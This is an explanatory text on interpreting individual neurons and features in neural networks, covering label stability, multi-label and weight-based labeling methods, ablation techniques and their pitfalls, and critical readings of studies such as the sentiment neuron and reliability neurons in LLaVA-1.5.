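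To measure how stable a label is, the researchers make 100 new datasets by drawing images from the original with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all. They relabel the neuron with each dataset. If the label is "dog" 60 times, "fur" 25 times, "wolf" 12 times and "grass" 3 times, their method reports the set {dog, fur, wolf}, which accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. They apply the procedure to Network Dissection and to CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to words without annotated images.

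| Network | Share of runs won by the most frequent label, Network Dissection | Same, CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs, Network Dissection | Same, CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 67% | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91% | 51% | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 28% | 54% | 7.0 | 5.6 |

Network Dissection is the more stable method on two networks but much less stable on the third. On ConvNeXt-Base, even its most frequent label appeared in little more than a quarter of the runs on average, so anyone who ran the program once would have had a good chance of publishing a label that a slightly different sample would have changed. Repeated runs can check for this, and 100 repetitions of CLIP-Dissect added only about 30% to the running time because the program can reuse the activations.

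Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the reported set contains the right label, if that label is on the list and fits better than every other label by some margin. Near-synonyms such as "snake" and "serpent" make that margin very small. The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, but they all draw on the same original images. If those images are misleading, all 100 runs can produce the same wrong label.

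### Several labels for one neuron

A single label can't describe a polysemantic unit well, however good the metric. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses language models to write several labels. GPT-4o reads a neuron's top examples, lists everything that might explain them, and splits the list into separate conditions. A clustering program groups similar conditions, and GPT-4o revises one label from each group up to five times. In each round, it writes eight candidates and keeps the one with the highest correlation between predicted and actual activations. A version of Llama 3.1 trained for this task makes the predictions.

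The researchers tested the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three language models. The ranges below cover the four layers.

| Model | Labels per neuron | Score without revision | Score with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Revision helped in every layer, but a correlation of 0.5 means that the predictions account for only about a quarter of the variation in the activations. Some of the gain may come from labels that suit this particular simulator, because revision selects candidates by the same score used to measure its success. The only numerical comparison is with the system's own labels before revision, so it doesn't show that several labels predict better than one. Neurons that fire often also give the system more examples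 to learn from than rarely active ones.

The number of labels a neuron gets may differ from the number of distinct things it responds to. For one neuron in Llama, an earlier method produced a single label about American cities, often with universities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. NeuronScope produced three: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and the names of populated places anywhere in the world. These labels describe one idea at three levels of breadth rather than three unrelated meanings, so they lead to different predictions. The second and third imply that the neuron will respond to "Auburn", a university town, but the first doesn't. Only the third implies a response to a village with no link to a notable institution.

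### Making new inputs to test a label

If a label is right, new inputs made to fit it should activate the unit. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, build a labeling system for image networks around this test. The system keeps only neurons with a clear preference, those whose 99th-percentile activation is at least about ten times the median. For each neuron, it crops the 20 top examples to the region with the strongest response, groups similar crops, and uses CLIP to pick from a list the two phrases that best fit each group.

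An image generator then draws pictures from each phrase. The phrase's activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do. For one neuron in ResNet-18, the system proposed "small round beards", which had an activation rate of 26%, and "curly dense coat", which had a rate of 98%. The researchers therefore rejected "small round beards". Both phrases had come from the neuron's strongest examples, and looking at those examples again might not have settled which was right.

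On ResNet-50, the system's labels had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, the best competitor. But the researchers discard labels that score below the initial average and then compute the average again. If half of a system's labels scored 90% and half scored 50%, this would raise its average from 70% to 90% without improving any label. Without this step, their system scored 73%, which is fairer to compare with 58%. The choice of neurons with a clear preference may also have raised this score.

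The activation rate also measures only whether things that fit the label activate the neuron, not whether other things do too. "Sunday" would pass as a label for the weekend unit, because the unit always responds to Sunday. The pictures also show more than the labeled feature. A generated picture of a curly dense coat probably shows a whole dog, and the neuron might be responding to its ears. Varying the coat while keeping the rest of the dog the same would be a better test.

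The generator must also be able to produce the right kind of picture. The system's average activation rate was 84% for a network trained on ordinary scenes but 75% for one trained on satellite images, which look very different from the generator's pictures. A low rate can therefore result from unsuitable pictures rather than a wrong label.

### Reading a neuron from its weights

All these methods depend on a sample of inputs. Avrahamy and colleagues instead use a neuron's weights, which are the same for every input. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final list of numbers by a matrix U. Multiplying a neuron's list of weights w by U also gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the tokens with the most extreme scores suggest what the neuron is about. For a polysemantic neuron, however, these tokens are often a confusing mix.

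The researchers' method, ROTATE, looks for simpler directions close to w. It relies on kurtosis, a number that is high when a few values are extreme and the rest are nearly equal. If 1 token in 100 has a score of 10 and the others have 0, the kurtosis is about 95. If half the tokens have 10 and half have 0, it is −2. Avrahamy and colleagues found that neurons known to promote a single concept tend to have a high kurtosis. The method therefore searches for a direction v that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

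−λ · log(1 + kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The logarithm rewards directions that single out a few tokens. The rest of the formula penalizes directions that point away from the neuron's weights, and the constant λ sets the balance between the two. After finding a direction, which the researchers call a vocabulary channel, the method hides the tokens that stand out in it and searches again, 50 times in all.

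For one neuron in Gemma 2, these channels include one for "negative" and "positive" and another for "until". The neuron's activation reaches 2.76 on code with minus signs and comparisons, and −4.53 on a sentence that contains "it wasn't until 1817". Someone who looked only at the top examples would see the code and miss the stronger, negative response to "until".

Finding the channels doesn't require inputs, but labeling them does. A language model writes each label from the channel's 50 top tokens and from texts in a 2-million-token sample that strongly activate the channel, so the labels can still reflect some of the sample's biases.

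To test the labels, the researchers had a language model write 40 texts that fit each label and 40 that did not. A label passed if the neuron's average activation was significantly higher on the texts that fit. Across two layers in each of two language models, between 46% and 71% of the labels passed, compared with 33% to 49% for labels based on sparse features and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. In three of the four layers, roughly half or more of the labels failed or barely passed, even though the difference in activation did not have to be large.

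They also merged each neuron's channel labels into longer descriptions and compared these with Choi and colleagues' labels, which come from top examples. Another language model read a text that activated the neuron and chose the description that explained it better. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, ROTATE's descriptions were chosen in 63% to 69% of comparisons. ROTATE's descriptions also did well in this range against labels based on both top examples and the neuron's raw token scores, but the two were nearly tied on the top 100 texts. This fits the earlier evidence that top examples describe a unit's strongest responses better than its ordinary ones.

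However, the comparison favors long descriptions. Each ROTATE description combines information from dozens of channels, so it has many chances to mention something relevant to a given text. The judge considers only texts that activated the neuron, so a description isn't penalized for also mentioning things that never activate it. ROTATE also can't describe components that don't correspond to particular tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues give the examples of components that regulate the model's confidence and components that track a word's position in the text.

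## Testing whether the unit affects the output

Even a well-tested label describes only what a unit responds to. The rest of the network may make little use of that response, as seemed to be true of Zeiler and Fergus's channel for the lettering on a car. To find out whether a unit affects the output, a person can estimate how much its activation contributes, or change the activation and see whether the output changes.

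### A strong response with little influence

Suppose an output score is a weighted sum of two units. Unit A has an activation of 8 and a weight of 0.01, and unit B has an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 3. Their contributions are

A: 8 · 0.01 = 0.08

B: 0.5 · 3 = 1.5

On a shared color scale, A looks bright and B looks almost black, yet B contributes nearly 19 times as much to the score. If B's weight were −3, B would lower the score by 1.5, but the display would look the same.

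A unit deep inside a network has no single weight that connects it to the output. The usual substitute is the gradient of the score y with respect to the unit's activation a. The estimated contribution is then

a · ∂y/∂a.

For a weighted sum, the gradient is the weight, so the estimate is exact. In other cases, the estimate relies on the score continuing to change at its current rate as the activation falls to zero. This holds in one of the three cases in the table.

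| Score | Activations | Activation × gradient | Actual drop when the activation is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | a = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ReLU(a − 5) | a = 8 | 8 | 3 |
| a + b, but never more than 1 | a = 1, b = 1 | 0 for each | 0 for either alone, 1 for both |

In the second row, the score is 3 and stops falling once a drops below 5, so the estimate is too high. In the third row, the score is at its maximum, much like a class probability close to 100%. Small changes to either unit don't affect the score, so the estimate is zero for both, even though the score depends entirely on them.

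*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) compares these quantities in a network that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Over 100 sentences, the activations of the network's 256 filters had a correlation of only 0.19 with the effect of ablating them. For activation times gradient, the correlation was 0.99, which the paper calls "somewhat artifactual". It is probably this high because only a layer of ten neurons lies between the filters and the score, so the score is close to a weighted sum of the activations, and activation times gradient nearly equals the effect of ablation. This does not explain the low correlation for activations, which is the relevant result for someone looking at a display of activations.

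Activation times gradient estimates every unit's effect with one backward pass, while ablation requires a separate run for each unit. It therefore makes sense to use the estimates to choose a shortlist of units to ablate.

### How to run an ablation

1. Choose a unit or a group of units, and write down which outputs should change and which should not.
2. Run the network on inputs it did not see in training, and record the outputs.
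3. Run it on the same inputs again, but replace the chosen activations with another value.
4. Compare the outputs, both overall and for each class.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with several sets of randomly chosen units of the same number.

The replacement value in step 3 affects what the test measures. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 9 and 11, with an average of 10, and its weight is 3. Setting the activation to zero lowers the score by 27 to 33. But the unit's contribution to the score varies by at most 6 between inputs, and the later layers adapted to the large constant part during training. Setting the activation to its average changes the score by at most 3, which is a better measure of what the unit adds for a particular input.

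The average can be an unusual value too. A unit that is 0 on 95% of inputs and 10 on the rest has an average of 0.5, which it never produces. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared setting channels to zero with setting them to their averages in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Using the averages did significantly more damage. These networks used ReLU, so zero may have been an ordinary value for many channels. Morcos and colleagues warn that fixing a unit at a very unlikely value would probably hurt the network drastically, and such damage is weak evidence of what the unit normally does.

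A third choice is to replace the unit's activation with its activation on another input, picked at random, and to average the results over several such inputs. The unit does produce each of these values, but a value may not fit the other activations. For instance, a bed detector's response to a bedroom may end up among activations for a beach.

Ablation can also put false information into a network. In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, a text about music gave the activations (1, 1). If someone sets the first neuron to zero during that text, the layer outputs (0, 1), which the later layers will treat as a signal for ships. The output may change a lot, and the experimenter may correctly conclude that the network needs the first neuron to recognize music, but some of the change comes from the false signal for ships.

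### Do selective units matter more?

People who study single units tend to pick ones that respond to one kind of thing. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such units are more important than others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A channel that averages 9 on one class and 1 on the rest scores 0.8. A score of 0 means the channel responds equally to every class, and 1 means it responds to a single class.

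Morcos and colleagues then ablated units one at a time and measured how much worse the network performed. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels again did no more damage than removing others. They concluded that studying highly selective units, or synthesizing inputs that maximally activate single units, may be misleading.

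They also point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. A channel that detects floppy ears responds to many breeds of dog, so it could have a clear label but low class selectivity.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of the damage. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they removed a channel in the fifth layer that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 percentage points.

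The test set had 200 photographs per class, or 73,000 in all, so the overall drop of 0.2 points means about 146 extra mistakes. Youth hostels account for 46 of these and bedrooms for 30, together about half. The 23-point drop for youth hostels lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so a unit that matters a great deal for one class can look useless in the average.

For more than half of the channels in that layer, removing the channel lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 drops will usually be above zero even for an irrelevant channel, because some answers change by chance. If removing such a channel turned about five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right per class on average, the worst class would still have around nine fewer correct answers, a drop of 4 to 5 points. Drops of 23 and 50 points are much larger. When Zhou and colleagues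 removed random mixtures of channels instead, accuracy on the worst class fell less, so picking the worst class doesn't fully explain the effect.

The two sets of results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective channels reduced overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. This makes sense, since a channel that responds to one class would contribute little to the other 364.

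Differences between the networks may also explain part of the dispute. Most of the convolutional networks in the first study used batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. The AlexNet with the bed channel apparently did not, and when Zhou and colleagues added batch normalization to it, single channels carried less information about particular classes.

For someone with a display in front of her, the practical question is whether it predicts the damage. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess which class would suffer most from a channel's removal, using how well the channel matched each of about 1,200 annotated concepts. It was right for 39% of channels, compared with about 0.3% for picking a class at random. A good match with a concept is thus a real clue to what a channel is for, but the guess was still wrong for six channels in ten. (Even a correct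 guess concerns how the network recognizes bedrooms, and doesn't justify calling any particular room a bedroom.)

The same problem with averages occurs in language models. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) ablates neurons that respond to words in a particular role, such as the person who performs an action. Removing these "agent" neurons from one model raised its overall score from 5.4% to 11.2%. According to the paper, the most common roles dominate the overall score, so it may not reflect the effect on the role in question. The result also comes from a single training run, and scores this low make the apparent improvement hard to interpret.

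### The sentiment neuron

In 2017, Radford and colleagues reported that a language model trained on reviews contained a single neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. This "sentiment neuron" became one of the best-known examples of an interpretable unit. It also seemed to control the sentiment of the model's writing. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes fixing the neuron's output at +1 to make the model write positive text, or at −1 to make it write negative text.

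Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained a classifier to judge sentiment from the model's neurons. Without the sentiment neuron, the classifier did only marginally worse, and in some cases it may even have improved. A classifier using 100 random neurons could do better than one using only the sentiment neuron.

The sentiment neuron can be the best single predictor of sentiment and still be dispensable, because many weaker neurons together can be more accurate. If 101 neurons each indicated the right sentiment 60% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. The mistakes of real neurons overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

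These findings are compatible. Fixing the neuron at +1 is enough to push the model's text in one direction, and removing it from the classifier shows that other neurons contain much the same information. Neither experiment measures how much the model uses the neuron when it writes reviews without intervention. Testing that would require ablating the neuron while the model writes and measuring the text, rather than training a separate classifier.

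If many neurons represent sentiment together, an experimenter can remove the combination. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) does this for movie reviews by changing only the part of the activations that lies along a "sentiment direction". Doing this at every token and in every layer lowered the model's accuracy by 38 points, to 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Doing it only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much, apparently because the model had stored a summary of the preceding words there.

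This effect is much larger than that of removing one neuron, but the intervention was also much larger and was made on a different model. The researchers had also found the direction with a method that searches for directions that causally affect the output, so some effect was to be expected.

### When several units do the same job

If either of two units is enough to produce an output, removing just one of them doesn't change it. An experimenter who tests them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found signs of such redundancy in image classifiers. Some units mattered for most classes, some for only a few and some apparently for none. The network partly withstood damage because different units represented the same features.

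One remedy is to remove units in groups. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the channel whose loss most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. On average, removing five channels this way lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random channels had almost no effect. Selecting channels for the damage they do exaggerates the difference somewhat, but selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

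Removing a group of neurons can have the opposite effect from removing one. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) reports on neurons in a language model that seemed to be associated with literary prose. Removing one of them lowered a score for literary style by 13%, and removing five lowered it by 8%. But removing ten raised the score by 11%, and removing 50 raised it by 26%, from 0.793 to 0.997. The paper's suggested explanation is that the neurons may interfere with literary writing. Another possibility is that some side effect of damaging the model raises the score, and a comparison with removing 50 random neurons could help to test this. Under either explanation, a neuron can be active during good writing without contributing to its quality.

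In other cases, a few units account for most of the effect. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) ranks the neurons in each layer of a language model by their importance for an emotion and sets the top ones to zero. The measured emotion dropped sharply when two to four neurons per layer were zeroed, then hardly changed as the number rose to 128. But this measure adds up how far the activations at each layer point in an "emotion direction", so it does not show how a reader would judge the text.

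Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, see a deeper limitation in ablation. It removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units to begin with. They therefore trained networks from scratch to minimize

prediction error − α · average class selectivity.

A negative α penalizes selective units and a positive α rewards them. In one network trained on CIFAR-10, the penalty cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy. Cutting it about 20-fold, nearly to zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In another network, trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. Leavitt and Morcos also looked for selective combinations of units, in case selectivity had shifted there from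 single units, and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations too.

Networks can evidently classify pictures well without class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. The AlexNet with the bed channel had learned to use it, even if another training procedure might have produced a network that didn't. The stage of training may also matter, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data.

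### Five neurons in LLaVA-1.5

A more recent experiment used LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that answers questions about pictures. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) and *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) both report it. The papers share most of their authors and give the same results for LLaVA-1.5, so they count as one experiment rather than a finding and its replication.

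The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from a layer's 4,096 activations whether the model's answer would be correct. They then ablated the five neurons in the last layer that this classifier relied on most.

| Neurons ablated | Accuracy on all 200 questions | Accuracy on object identification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 100% |
| The top neuron alone | 54.5% | 100% |
| The top five together | 52.5% | 91.7% |
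| Five random neurons | 54.5% | 100% |

None of the top five units had a measurable effect on its own, even when the researchers forced its activation to an extreme of 100 or −100. Changing all five together lowered overall accuracy by 2.0 points and accuracy on object identification by 8.3 points. Mann and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's reliability depends on a small circuit.

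The drops in accuracy look smaller as counts. On 200 questions, 54.5% is 109 correct answers and 52.5% is 105, so ablating the five neurons led to four fewer correct answers. If the ablation changed exactly four answers and was equally likely to help or hurt each time, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight. The papers don't report the number of object identification questions, but 91.7% could be 11 correct answers out of 12, 22 out of 24, or 44 out of 48. The drop of 8.3 points may therefore come from a single question.

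The random control is also weak, because the table shows only one result for five random neurons. One chosen neuron's activation differed by an average of 27 between right and wrong answers, while the activations of the next three differed by about 3. Removing a neuron whose activation varies that much could disrupt the model regardless of what the neuron represents. A better control would use many random sets of neurons, matched to the chosen neurons by the size of their activations. A figure caption in the first paper also gives an average drop of about 30% for single neurons, which contradicts the paper's text and table.

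The researchers found even smaller effects in two other models. Removing the ten neurons most useful for predicting correctness lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in PaliGemma and did not lower it in Qwen2-VL. Setting 2,000 random neurons to zero in Qwen2-VL, more than half of the layer, raised accuracy from 55% to 57%. Mann and colleagues conclude that these models spread the relevant information widely. They may be right, but Qwen2-VL also did slightly better when the researchers bypassed a whole component of the layer, so perhaps the model barely needed that component for these questions. The test also had only 100 questions, and if they were yes-or-no questions, guessing would score about 50%, so accuracy had little room to fall from 55%.

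The second paper calls the effect in LLaVA-1.5 moderate and says the neurons contribute to the model's reliability. Given the counts, even these claims need to be confirmed on a few thousand questions.

### Removing a sparse feature

Sparse features offer a way to remove something more specific than a neuron. Let x be the list of activations at one token, f_j the activation of feature j, and d_j that feature's direction in the layer. The experimenter replaces x with

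x′ = x − f_j · d_j

and lets the network continue from there. In the layer with two neurons, the music feature has an activation of 1 and the direction (1, 1). Removing it from a text about music gives (0, 0), which contains no music and, unlike the result of ablating the first neuron, no ships either.

This test works only as well as the features match what the network represents. The text about a cat on a ship also activates the music feature, so removing that feature removes information about the cat and the ship. An experimenter who trusts the label will mistake the result for evidence about music.

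The formula also keeps the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If an experimenter instead passes on the autoencoder's reconstruction with one feature removed, the network loses both the feature and the unreconstructed part, and either could change the output. To isolate the feature's effect, the experimenter has to compare that output with the network's output on the full reconstruction.

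For example, the Qwen team removed unwanted Chinese from an English answer by suppressing a feature for Chinese. This is a stronger test than most neuron ablations because the team predicted a specific change and got it. One could suppress other features that were equally active in the same answer to see whether any comparable disturbance would have had the same effect. One could also repeat the test on many prompts and check that the English did not get worse.

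However, changing a model's behavior by editing a feature doesn't prove that the feature is the right unit of description. Korznikov and colleagues' edits worked about as well with random or nearly random directions. Redundancy also remains a problem, because if several features respond to Chinese, suppressing one may have no effect even though the model needs the group.

### From a vague claim to a test

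In their paper on falsifiable research, Leavitt and Morcos go through four versions of a loose idea about feature-selective neurons to show how to turn it into one an experiment could refute.

| Version | Hypothesis | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work. | "Foundation" is so vague that no result could contradict it. |
| Weak | If feature selectivity is important, networks should contain feature-selective neurons. | It is testable, but such neurons could exist without being important. |
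| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons should lower accuracy. | It names an experiment and a result, but not which inputs should suffer. |
| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for a feature, such as curves, should lower accuracy on inputs with that feature, in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. If the network instead represents the feature across many neurons, ablating the right combination should do more damage than ablating single neurons. | It makes specific predictions and includes a rival explanation. |

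Top examples, synthesized images and labels show only that a unit responds to something, so they can support only the weak version. Morcos and colleagues tested roughly the average version, with classes in place of features, and their results counted against it. Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing the strong version. They looked at each class separately and found that removing more selective channels did more damage to the class each channel affected most. But they compared single channels with random mixtures, not with the mixture that best represents beds, so the rival explanation in the strong version remains open.

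Leavitt and Morcos write that the strong version separates what is necessary from what is sufficient. That seems too generous, since both of its experiments remove something, and removal can only show that the removed part was necessary. To test whether a unit is sufficient, one has to activate it where it would normally be inactive, as people did with the sentiment neuron. For the bed channel, that would mean raising its activation on photographs of rooms without beds and counting how often the network then outputs "bedroom" or "youth hostel".
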